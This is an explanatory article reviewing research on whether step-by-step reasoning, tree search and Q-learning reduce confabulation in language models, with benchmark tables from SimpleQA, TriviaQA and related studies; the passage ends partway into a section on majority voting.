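# Whether search, Q-learning and step-by-step reasoning reduce confabulation in language models

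## What confabulation is, how it is measured, and why these techniques were expected to help

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one of the likely ones. Developers first fit the model to very large collections of text, then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. The resulting systems write fluently about nearly anything, including subjects they learned little or nothing about in training. They commonly confabulate, which means they present false or unsupported claims as fact. Most researchers call this hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of their co-authors. The chatbot confidently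 gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

One proposed way to reduce confabulation is to have models work through a question before answering it. In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps first. In tree search, a program has the model write several alternative continuations and pursues the promising ones. Q-learning estimates how much reward each possible next step will eventually bring. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. Whether any of these techniques reduces confabulation depends partly on what causes the false claims and partly on how researchers count them.

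### Where false claims come from

Sometimes the model never learned the fact, as is probably the case with Kalai's birthday. OpenAI points out that a model cannot work out an arbitrary, rarely mentioned fact like this from the rest of what it has read. By contrast, models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows regular patterns that they can learn from text.

A model may also have stored a fact but fail to produce it on request. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly state where Oasis first played, yet fail to answer when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

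A model can also recall the facts it needs and then reason from them incorrectly. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives an example test question about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. The answer is 30 years. A model that recalls both birth dates correctly can still subtract them incorrectly and state the wrong number as confidently as the right one.

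All of these failures end in a wrong answer, so a count of errors cannot separate them. To tell missing facts from failed recall, Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the passage leading up to a fact, cut off just before the answer. If the model gave the right answer in more than half of its gradable replies, they counted the fact as stored. They counted a fact as known only if the model, without the passage, gave mostly right answers to each of four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them without a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Models have probably stored a smaller share of the facts that appear only in obscure places, because developers tend to favour Wikipedia as training text.

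The right remedy for an error depends on its cause. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters, asking each question six times. It treated a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if none were. After a change of prompt, the models got 4–24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt. Even a harmless change could cause errors. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but it switched to the Arctic fox under a prompt that merely asked for factual and precise answers.

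The researchers next tried to correct the errors by adding an instruction to be entirely factual regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the wrong answers about facts the models had demonstrably stored, but at most 3.2% of those about missing facts. These are small models from 2024, and an added instruction is a much weaker intervention than a long reasoning trace, but the limit on missing facts should still apply to longer reasoning. More deliberation can't supply a fact that training left out, unless the model can consult documents or infer the answer from other things it has stored. Otherwise, the remaining option is to abstain, with a reply such as "I don't know".

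Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the word confabulation more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly names the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names it as KRAS G12D. Kalai's three birthdays also fit this definition. It excludes misconceptions that a model repeats every time and systematic failures of reasoning, because Farquhar and colleagues think that these have different mechanisms and need different treatment. Their definition suits a method that detects errors by asking the same question again. The broad sense is more useful for judging deliberation, because an error that a model repeats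 consistently misleads readers at least as much as a random one.

### How researchers count it

The usual test is the closed-book question, a factual question that the model must answer from memory, without documents or web access. Four collections of such questions come up again and again:

- SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, contains 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, all chosen so that at least one of four OpenAI models had got them wrong.
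- SimpleQA Verified is a selection of 1,000 of these questions from which Haas and colleagues removed wrong labels and near-duplicates (the original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities).
- TriviaQA is an older set of trivia questions that Wei and colleagues already considered too easy for the best models of 2024, though it still serves in experiments on smaller ones.
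- PersonQA is OpenAI's in-house set of questions about publicly known facts on people.

SimpleQA uses a language model to grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Let C, W and A be the shares of all questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and abstained from, so that C + W + A = 1. Accuracy is C and the error rate is W. The conditional hallucination rate, W / (W + A), is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

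The choice between these measures can reverse a conclusion. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its small models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The table lists them with some older results from Wei and colleagues. The conditional hallucination rates are calculated from the shares of wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model | Right (C) | Wrong (W) | Abstained (A) | Conditional hallucination rate | Source |
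|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | OpenAI |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 98% | Wei and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 99% | Wei and colleagues |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 69% | Wei and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 21% | Wei and colleagues |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many false answers and almost never abstains when it fails to find the right one. Wei and colleagues describe a score that gives one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and −p for a wrong answer. On that score o4-mini averages 0.24 − 0.75p and gpt-5-thinking-mini averages 0.22 − 0.26p, so the two are equal when p is about 0.04. o4-mini therefore scores higher only if a false answer does less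 than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good, and few users of a medical or legal assistant would weigh false answers that lightly.

Both of these are reasoning models, trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering, so the presence of reasoning cannot explain the gap between 75% and 26%. OpenAI attributes the gap to guessing when uncertain, which raises accuracy a little and produces many more errors. Among the older models, o1-mini was an early reasoning model and GPT-4o-mini was not. They were right about equally often, but o1-mini abstained far more. Reasoning may explain that difference, but so may other differences in how the two models were trained, and the table cannot show which mattered.

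No single column in the table is enough to judge a model. Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest error rate because it declined three questions in four; it answered only about one in twenty correctly. The conditional hallucination rate can also hide differences in accuracy. GPT-4o gave a third fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o-mini because it got more questions right, yet both score 98–99% because they rarely abstained. When a technique lowers the error rate, one must therefore also check the abstentions to see whether the model answered more questions correctly or only declined more.

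SimpleQA's summary metric is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, C / (C + W). On this metric, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores roughly 30 and o4-mini roughly 24. Wei and colleagues warn that guessing can still raise a model's F-score, so they also describe the version with an explicit penalty for wrong answers.

These tests can also fail to separate confident errors from hedged ones. SimpleQA's graders count a reply as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer "in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged". A wrong footballer's name followed by "I am not totally sure" can therefore count the same as a flat assertion, although a hedged guess is hardly a claim that the model presents as fact. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) makes the same criticism of the field, arguing that most evaluations do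 not distinguish errors made with high confidence from errors expressed with suitable doubt.

The other concerns length. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models on the same factual questions, asked both alone and as part of a longer request. A model could give Einstein's date of birth when asked directly but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on a fact's position in the longer answer, and right and wrong answers tended to come in runs. A good result on SimpleQA is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in essays and reports, where one reply may contain dozens of claims.

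### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Search and Q-learning were developed for problems such as games, in which a player makes a series of moves and then wins or loses. To use them on a language model, researchers have to describe writing in the same terms.

The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far. An action is the next piece of text, which may be a single token, a sentence or a whole step of reasoning. The first state, s₀, is the prompt, and each next state, sₜ₊₁, is sₜ with the action aₜ added at the end. A reward is a number that measures how good the outcome is. It may come only after the final answer or after every step.

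The model is the policy, written π(a | s), which assigns a probability to each possible next step given the current state. A rollout is the text the policy generates from some point to the end of the answer. The evaluator scores the answer or a step within it, and can be a trained reward model, another language model, a person or an ordinary program.

In the earlier question about Watts and Terry, the state is the question, and two possible first actions are giving Watts's date of birth and immediately answering "25 years". To estimate the value of each action, one can sample twenty rollouts that begin with it and give each a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If fourteen of the rollouts that begin with the date of birth end correctly, the estimated value of that first step is 14/20, or 0.7. This is an estimate of its Q-value, the total reward to expect after taking a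 given step in a given state and continuing in a stated way. Starting with "25 years" will probably score close to zero.

In this picture, ordinary generation samples one action after another from the policy and keeps each one. Step-by-step reasoning works the same way but adds actions before the answer. Tree search tries several actions from the same state and uses an evaluator to decide which to extend. Q-learning uses experience with rewards to estimate how good each action is, and these estimates can then guide the choice of action.

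Developers must choose how much text counts as one action. Lambert (2023), in _The Q* hypothesis_, points out that developers who trained models on human feedback at the time mostly gave one score to an entire response. Training then treats the whole response as a single action, and the score doesn't show which sentences made it better or worse. Scoring each reasoning step separately would remove that limitation, if a person or program can judge the steps.

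Understanding AI's _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project_ explains the comparison between language models and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the top-ranked Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo used one neural network to propose promising moves and another to estimate which side a position favoured. It could play against itself endlessly because the rules of Go settle who has won. A language model could improve in a similar way only if a program could check its answers automatically. That is easy for a mathematics problem with a known solution, but a biography of a minor politician usually has no answer key, and an evaluator that works from memory may have the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it evaluates.

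### The Q* reports of November 2023

Researchers had worked on all three techniques separately for years before a leak brought them together in public discussion. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Reuters, 2023) reported that several staff researchers had written to the board before his dismissal about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters relied on two people familiar with the matter and, as Understanding AI notes, had not been able to see the letter.

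OpenAI declined to comment publicly but acknowledged in an internal message to staff that a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") existed. One unnamed person told Reuters that the new model, given vast computing resources, had solved certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, and that this had made researchers very optimistic. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the system could solve problems it had not seen before. Neither account, as relayed by Lambert and Understanding AI, described how the system worked.

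All accounts of the method were guesses, mostly based on the name. In reinforcement learning, Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action. A* is a search algorithm that extends the most promising partial path first, judging each path by its length so far plus an estimate of the length remaining. Lambert first guessed that Q* merged Q-learning with A* search, an idea he called a "tin hat theory". Two days after the leak, he suggested more specifically that OpenAI was having a model write branching trees of reasoning steps, scoring every step with a second model, and then training on the scored steps. He also mentioned that the name might simply refer to the value function of the best possible policy.

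Understanding AI reached a similar conclusion, that Q* was an effort to combine language models with search in the style of AlphaGo, and admitted to having no inside sources. Its clues were circumstantial. OpenAI had recently hired Noam Brown, who had built programs that play poker and Diplomacy, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it likely that Q* was an attempt at planning. None of this established what OpenAI had built. (Wang and colleagues later published an algorithm of their own under the name Q*, which is a separate matter.)

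The guess mattered more than the leak because it described a method, in which a model reasons in steps, searches over the steps, and learns which ones lead to good answers. Understanding AI argued that techniques of this kind, though designed for mathematics, could have much broader applications. That argument makes it easy to hope that a model which evaluates its next sentence before writing it would stop making things up. But the reported evidence concerned only grade-school mathematics, where the question contains every fact needed for the solution and a program can check the result.

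There is good reason to expect step-by-step reasoning to reduce faulty inference. Understanding AI gives the example of a word problem about people exchanging apples, which amounts to one long calculation. Training text contains "5+6=11" thousands of times but probably never that entire calculation, so a model does better when it takes each small step separately and writes down the intermediate results. Step-by-step reasoning could plausibly help with failed recall too, since writing down related facts first may make the missing name more likely to come up.

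OpenAI states that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or its search and reasoning capabilities, because some questions cannot be answered, but that confabulation is avoidable because a model can abstain. Search and learned values only move a model towards whatever the evaluator scores highly, so when the model has never learned a fact, they will lead it to "I don't know" only if the evaluator scores that reply above a plausible invention.

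## Step-by-step reasoning: how it recovers facts and how it loses them

Step-by-step reasoning is the easiest of the three techniques to test on its own, because many recent models can answer with or without it. These hybrid models write a reasoning trace before the answer in thinking mode and answer directly when thinking is off. Both modes use the same weights and therefore the same stored facts, so a difference in accuracy between them should come from the trace.

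*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models may still write out inferences before the answer when thinking is switched off, and that they do so more as questions become more open-ended. Experiments that rely on this switch may therefore understate what reasoning contributes.

### How much a trace improves recall

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested three open models with and without reasoning. They used TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia) and, for comparison, competition mathematics problems (MATH). To turn reasoning off, they forced each model to start from an empty trace. The table gives the share of correct answers.

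| Model | TriviaQA, off → on | Natural Questions, off → on | MATH, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% → 60.1% | 24.6% → 30.7% | 25.9% → 80.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% → 55.1% | 23.1% → 28.0% | 71.6% → 85.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% → 12.7% | 6.8% → 7.4% | 65.5% → 64.9% |

Accuracy on the factual questions rose by 6.9 points on average. The two larger models gained about 14 points on TriviaQA, while the smallest gained less than one, perhaps because it has stored few of the facts.

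Calderon and colleagues, whose test separates stored facts from missing ones, found that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. In models built for reasoning, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not reliably recall without it. It recovered only 5–20% of the facts that the model had apparently not stored, and the model may have inferred some of those from other facts, or the test may have failed to detect that they were stored.

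Thinking helped most where the models' recall was weakest without it. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 20.1 points on facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points on facts from the most-read ones. GPT-5 improved by 19 points on reverse questions, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and by 12 points on direct ones. The models could already pick the answer to a reverse question from a list of options about as easily as the answer to a direct one, so they had stored the connection but had trouble producing it. Even with thinking, the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

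In this experiment, better recall reduced confabulation. The prompt asked for a bare answer, and fewer than 5% of replies were abstentions or otherwise impossible to grade. When the model could not recall a fact, it therefore usually gave false answers, and recovering the fact removed most of them. The result does not carry over directly to a model that says "I don't know" when it cannot recall a fact.

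Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked whether thinking brings out answers that a model would otherwise almost never give. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and on 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions. The latter follow four fixed templates, such as who wrote a given work or who is married to a given person. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right:

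pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k answers that are all not right) / (ways to choose any k answers)

If 5 of the 100 answers to a question are right, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 42% and pass@100 is 100%. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, including pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy. The gain often grew with k. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled.

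Pass@k can rise even as a model confabulates more. Suppose a model is asked for a name 100 times. Without thinking, it abstains every time, and with thinking, it gives the right name twice and a wrong one 98 times. Thinking raises its pass@100 from 0 to 100% and its error rate from 0 to 98%. A user normally sees one answer and cannot tell whether it is one of the two right ones. Pass@k measures what a model could get right if something else picked out the right sample. Even pass@1 counts an abstention the same as a false answer.

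### Why writing first helps

A reasoning trace is obviously useful when a question requires several steps, but 903 of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified ask for a single fact. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that the more complex questions benefited more from thinking, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison. They then tested two other explanations for why thinking helps, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

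One explanation is that a longer trace gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the words are, because the model does a fixed amount of processing for each token. To test this, the researchers replaced each trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length, and had the model answer again. On SimpleQA Verified, the model was right 20.6% of the time without thinking and 26.2% with the filler. On EntityQuestions, its accuracy rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single "Let me think." helped less than the full-length filler, so the benefit did not come only from being in thinking mode.

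In one case, the model was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. The trace only restated the question and planned a web search that the model could not run. Long filler also produced 2018, but the single short sentence did not. The answer therefore does not always depend on the words in the trace.

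On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved with more filler until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

The other explanation is that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. They extracted the facts from each trace, deleted those that repeated the question or stated its answer, and gave the model the remaining list. The list improved pass@k more than filler of the same length did, even with thinking off. On EntityQuestions, the model did as well with the list in place of the trace as it did with the full trace. In one example, with thinking off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, its trace listed the kings in order. When given that list without the statement naming the tenth king, the model correctly answered Birendra.

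Gekhman and colleagues conclude that recalled facts account for most of the benefit. That may be true of pass@k, but when the model gets only one attempt, filler does nearly as well as normal thinking. Normal thinking scored 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, measured on slightly fewer questions, against 26.2% and 55.4% for filler. So at least three quarters of the gain in single-attempt accuracy seems to need no meaningful text.

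Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, offer separate evidence for priming. They trained a model to write short factual statements for a second, unchanged copy, which then answered the question directly. Both copies also saw a few loosely related facts from documents, so this was not strictly a closed-book test. With Qwen3-8B, the added statements raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 50.9% to 59.7%, close to the 60.1% the model reached in its own thinking mode. However, the statements could contain the answer, so some of the gain may come from the first copy passing it on. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model without reasoning training, gained nothing when the researchers prompted it to reason (51.6% without reasoning and 51.2% with it), so models may have to learn to use a reasoning trace for recall.

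Reasoning models may not yet have learned to use reasoning very well to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of models that already reasoned before answering. GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, and even GPT-5.2 gained about a point on each. On mathematics, the same words slightly lowered the accuracy of three of the four models tested.

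Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for an exact answer, 0.5 for a reply that contained the answer and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for bad formatting. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. The rise on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not statistically significant. The traces grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average but did not look better reasoned; the trained model often stated the right answer earlier. The reward also gave the model no incentive to abstain, since "I don't know" scored zero, the same as a false answer.

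### False facts in the trace

If a model uses the facts in its trace to find the answer, false facts could lead it to a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with web search, check every fact extracted from 100 traces per question. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They excluded traces that had no facts and traces with facts that the checker could not confirm or refute.

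On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the shares were 71.1% and 32.2%. But these figures combine easy and hard questions, and a hard question could lead to both false facts and a wrong answer without one causing the other.

To control for difficulty, the researchers compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They used questions with at least ten traces of each kind and left out those on which both kinds were always right or always wrong. They then plotted the share of right answers among hallucinated traces against the share among clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with slope 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

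This supports a real but modest effect, so difficulty probably accounts for much of the pooled gap. Even the modest effect is uncertain. Some clean shares were estimated from as few as ten traces, and that imprecision flattens a fitted line by itself. A false fact may also be a symptom of a sample that was already going wrong. The checker was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so it may have counted some obscure truths as false. A manual check found no mistakes, but it covered only twenty verdicts.

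The researchers also estimated how much choosing among reasoning traces could improve accuracy. Keeping only traces that recalled some facts raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same two filters raised it from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%. The selection was simulated and relied on web search to check the facts, and a system that can check every step this way could usually look up the answer directly. The finding is more useful for training, where developers could, for example, reward a model for traces whose facts are correct.

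### Right answers that thinking spoils

An improvement in average accuracy can hide losses on individual questions. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models' answers to each question with thinking off and on. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, thinking corrected a wrong answer on 11.74% of all questions and turned a right answer wrong on 7.50%. The new errors cancelled nearly two thirds of the corrections, leaving a net gain of 4.24 points.

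The table shows how this changes with model size. The first three columns of figures are for TriviaQA. The net gains are corrected minus spoiled answers, in percentage points. NQ_Open is a version of Natural Questions, and PopQA is another set of factual questions.

| Qwen3 size | Right without thinking | Corrected | Spoiled | Net, TriviaQA | Net, NQ_Open | Net, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
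| 1.7B | 24.7% | 12.32% | 5.38% | +6.94 | +4.10 | −0.01 |
| 4B | 39.8% | 12.15% | 5.83% | +6.32 | +3.44 | +1.97 |
| 8B | 52.2% | 11.74% | 7.50% | +4.24 | +1.30 | +2.51 |
| 14B | 59.1% | 10.45% | 6.75% | +3.70 | +1.06 | +1.66 |
| 32B | 61.2% | 10.22% | 6.27% | +3.95 | +1.99 | +2.68 |

Larger models gained less from thinking on TriviaQA, partly because they had fewer wrong answers to correct. Thinking still commonly turned right answers into wrong ones at every model size. On NQ_Open, it corrected 8.95% of the 14B model's answers but made 7.89% wrong, a net gain of about one percentage point.

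Some of these reversals would happen without any thinking, because a model that is unsure of a fact may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next in the same mode. The net gain is therefore more reliable than either the corrected or the spoiled share. The grading also counts abstentions as wrong, so a spoiled answer may be an abstention rather than a false claim.

Still, some of the traces show a model reasoning its way from a right answer to a wrong one. Asked which country administers Christmas Island, one model correctly answered Australia with thinking off. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues found that traces leading away from a right answer often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

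Their remedy, MARGO, changes how reinforcement learning scores these traces. The usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer comes from thinking mode, comparing them can show which trace was best but not whether the model should have answered directly. MARGO therefore samples six answers with thinking and two without. A right answer scores +1 and any other reply −1, with a small bonus for correct formatting.

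Let R be the reward of one thinking answer, μ_T and μ_N the average rewards with and without thinking, and α the share of thinking answers in the group (here 0.75). Apart from a scaling factor, the thinking answer's advantage over the group is

(R − μ_T) + (1 − α)(μ_T − μ_N).

Suppose the model always answers a question correctly without thinking (μ_N = 1) but only half the time when it thinks (μ_T = 0). In a group of only thinking answers, a correct answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. In the mixed group, correct answers have an advantage of +0.75, with or without thinking, and wrong ones −1.25. Training on the mixed group therefore discourages traces that lose the fact more strongly than it encourages traces that keep it. If thinking does better than answering directly, the second term is positive and raises the advantage of thinking answers.

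Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on about 5,700 TriviaQA questions each, chosen because the two modes gave clearly different results. Average accuracy in thinking mode over six factual test sets rose from 22.81% to 25.49% for the 4B model and from 27.59% to 29.57% for the 8B model. Ordinary GRPO on the same questions reached only 23.31% and 27.92%. The 4B model turned fewer right answers into wrong ones on all three sets where the researchers measured this, and both models kept their mathematical ability. The choice of questions mattered, since training the 4B model on random TriviaQA questions produced almost no improvement.

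The largest gains were on SimpleQA Verified, where accuracy rose from 4.1% to 10.0% for the 4B model and from 4.6% to 9.0% for the 8B model. These results should be read with caution, because the 8B model rose only from 5.0% to 5.8% on the full SimpleQA, from which the Verified questions come. Both models still failed to answer at least nine in ten Verified questions correctly, and MARGO does not teach them to abstain on those, because an abstention scores the same −1 as an invented answer.

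### Longer thinking and abstention

The comparisons so far have been between some thinking and none, but many services also let users choose how long a model thinks. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied thinking time for 14 reasoning models on SimpleQA and two other sets of closed-book questions. They used the models' own settings where these existed, and for several open models they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to finish. They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", and they counted errors and abstentions separately.

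Longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. Some models improved at first, but further thinking helped little. These results are compatible with the accuracy gains from turning thinking on, which Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge.

Error rates often rose with more thinking. On SimpleQA, they rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Most of the increase came from the models abstaining less often. Of the new errors that gpt-oss-20b made with more thinking, 95.0% were on questions it had declined to answer with less thinking.

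Longer thinking lowered the SimpleQA error rate of two models, Grok-3 mini by 4.4 points and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by more than 12. Here too, the change came mostly from how often the models answered. When longer thinking removed a false answer, Grok-3 mini abstained 93.1% of the time and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B 88.8%, so they rarely replaced it with the correct one. Since longer thinking makes some models abstain more and others less, its effect on abstention probably depends on how developers trained each model.

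The traces of gpt-oss-20b suggest that it guesses an answer and then generates support for it. In one, it first proposed that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the year, which was wrong. On SimpleQA, the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. Zhao and colleagues describe this as appearing earlier, but the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the answer probably appeared after more text. The amount of text following the answer clearly grew, and in that text the model repeated and defended it.

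A model that only rereads its own output cannot end up with more information about the answer than its weights already hold, and Zhao and colleagues turn this limit into a formula. If a question has m equally likely answers and the weights hold I units of information about the right one, the chance of not giving the right answer is at least

1 − (I + log 2) / log m.

For a birthday the model never learned, I = 0 and m = 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. This bound is loose, since a pure guess fails 99.7% of the time. The formula counts an abstention as a failure, so it does not imply that the model must confabulate. The error rate is the share of questions the model attempts multiplied by the share of those attempts that are wrong. If nearly all attempts are guesses, a model that goes from attempting 30% of questions to 60% will roughly double its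 error rate.

Thinking longer worked much better when the model could find new information. With a search tool, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a set of difficult research questions rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as it used more computation, and its error rate fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, its accuracy stayed the same and its error rate rose by more than ten percentage points, even though it used nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens.

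### Whether errors compound

A common objection to long reasoning is that small errors add up. If each step is 95% reliable, the chance that ten steps are all correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and for twenty steps it is about 36%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the answer depends on every step and that the model never corrects a mistake.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because if one step of a question is hard for a model, the others often are too. Suppose each step is 100% reliable on half of questions and 90% reliable on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the model gets all ten steps right on about 67% of questions, because the errors cluster on the hard ones.

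The second assumption fits a long calculation better than it fits recall. A trace about the kings of Nepal is closer to a list of hints than to a chain of steps, so one false hint need not make the answer wrong. In the audit by Gekhman and colleagues, 26.4% of the traces with a false fact still led to the right answer on SimpleQA Verified, and 32.2% did on EntityQuestions.

When a model predicts what will happen next, each state it imagines depends on the one before. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with and without extended thinking, using situations with known answers. On questions that the model could answer by reading the description carefully, extended thinking reduced Sonnet's hallucination rate from 2.8% to 1.1% and Opus's from 3.7% to 1.7%. On causal questions, which required working out what would follow, it increased the rate from 19.7% to 24.0% for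 Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states, but this explanation remains a hypothesis.

Backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier step and revises it, removes the third assumption. Suppose that the model repairs a fraction d of its wrong steps and wrongly overturns a fraction f of its right ones. The reliability of each step becomes

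0.95(1 − f) + 0.05d.

If the model repairs half of its errors and never spoils a right step, each step is 97.5% reliable and ten steps all succeed about 78% of the time. But right steps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so backtracking helps only if f, the share of right steps the model overturns, is less than d/19, where d is the share of errors it repairs. For backtracking to help a model that repairs half of its errors, the model must overturn fewer than one in 38 right steps.

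Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is much easier in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, thinking corrected about 60% of Qwen3-8B's wrong direct answers and made about 1% of its right ones wrong. On TriviaQA, it corrected about 25% and made about 14% wrong. These figures are for whole answers and include some random reversals, so they are only a rough guide to single steps. The contrast makes sense because a model can check a calculation against the numbers in the problem, but can check a half-remembered name only against the same uncertain memory.

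Models also seem to backtrack less effectively than it appears from their traces. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that self-reflection mostly confirms a model's existing conclusion and rarely changes its final answer. It also lists a failure called flaw repetition, in which a model keeps returning to the same incorrect reasoning. According to studies it covers, reasoning models do better mainly because they try a wider range of solution paths, and less because each step is more accurate.

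## Tree search: choosing among alternative continuations

If reasoning models do better mainly by trying more solution paths, a program could make them try even more and keep the best one. Tree search does this without changing the model's weights, using extra computation on each question. It helps most when the model gives the right answer only rarely.

Language models can often produce a correct answer that they miss on the first attempt, but picking it out from the wrong ones is hard. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to recall facts more reliably. Given up to 256 attempts, the untrained versions could already state most of the facts that the trained models had learned to state on the first attempt.

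### Majority voting and best-of-N

The simplest method is majority voting, also called self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times independently, and a program returns the most common final answer. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) points out that this works with any reasoning model and requires no further training.

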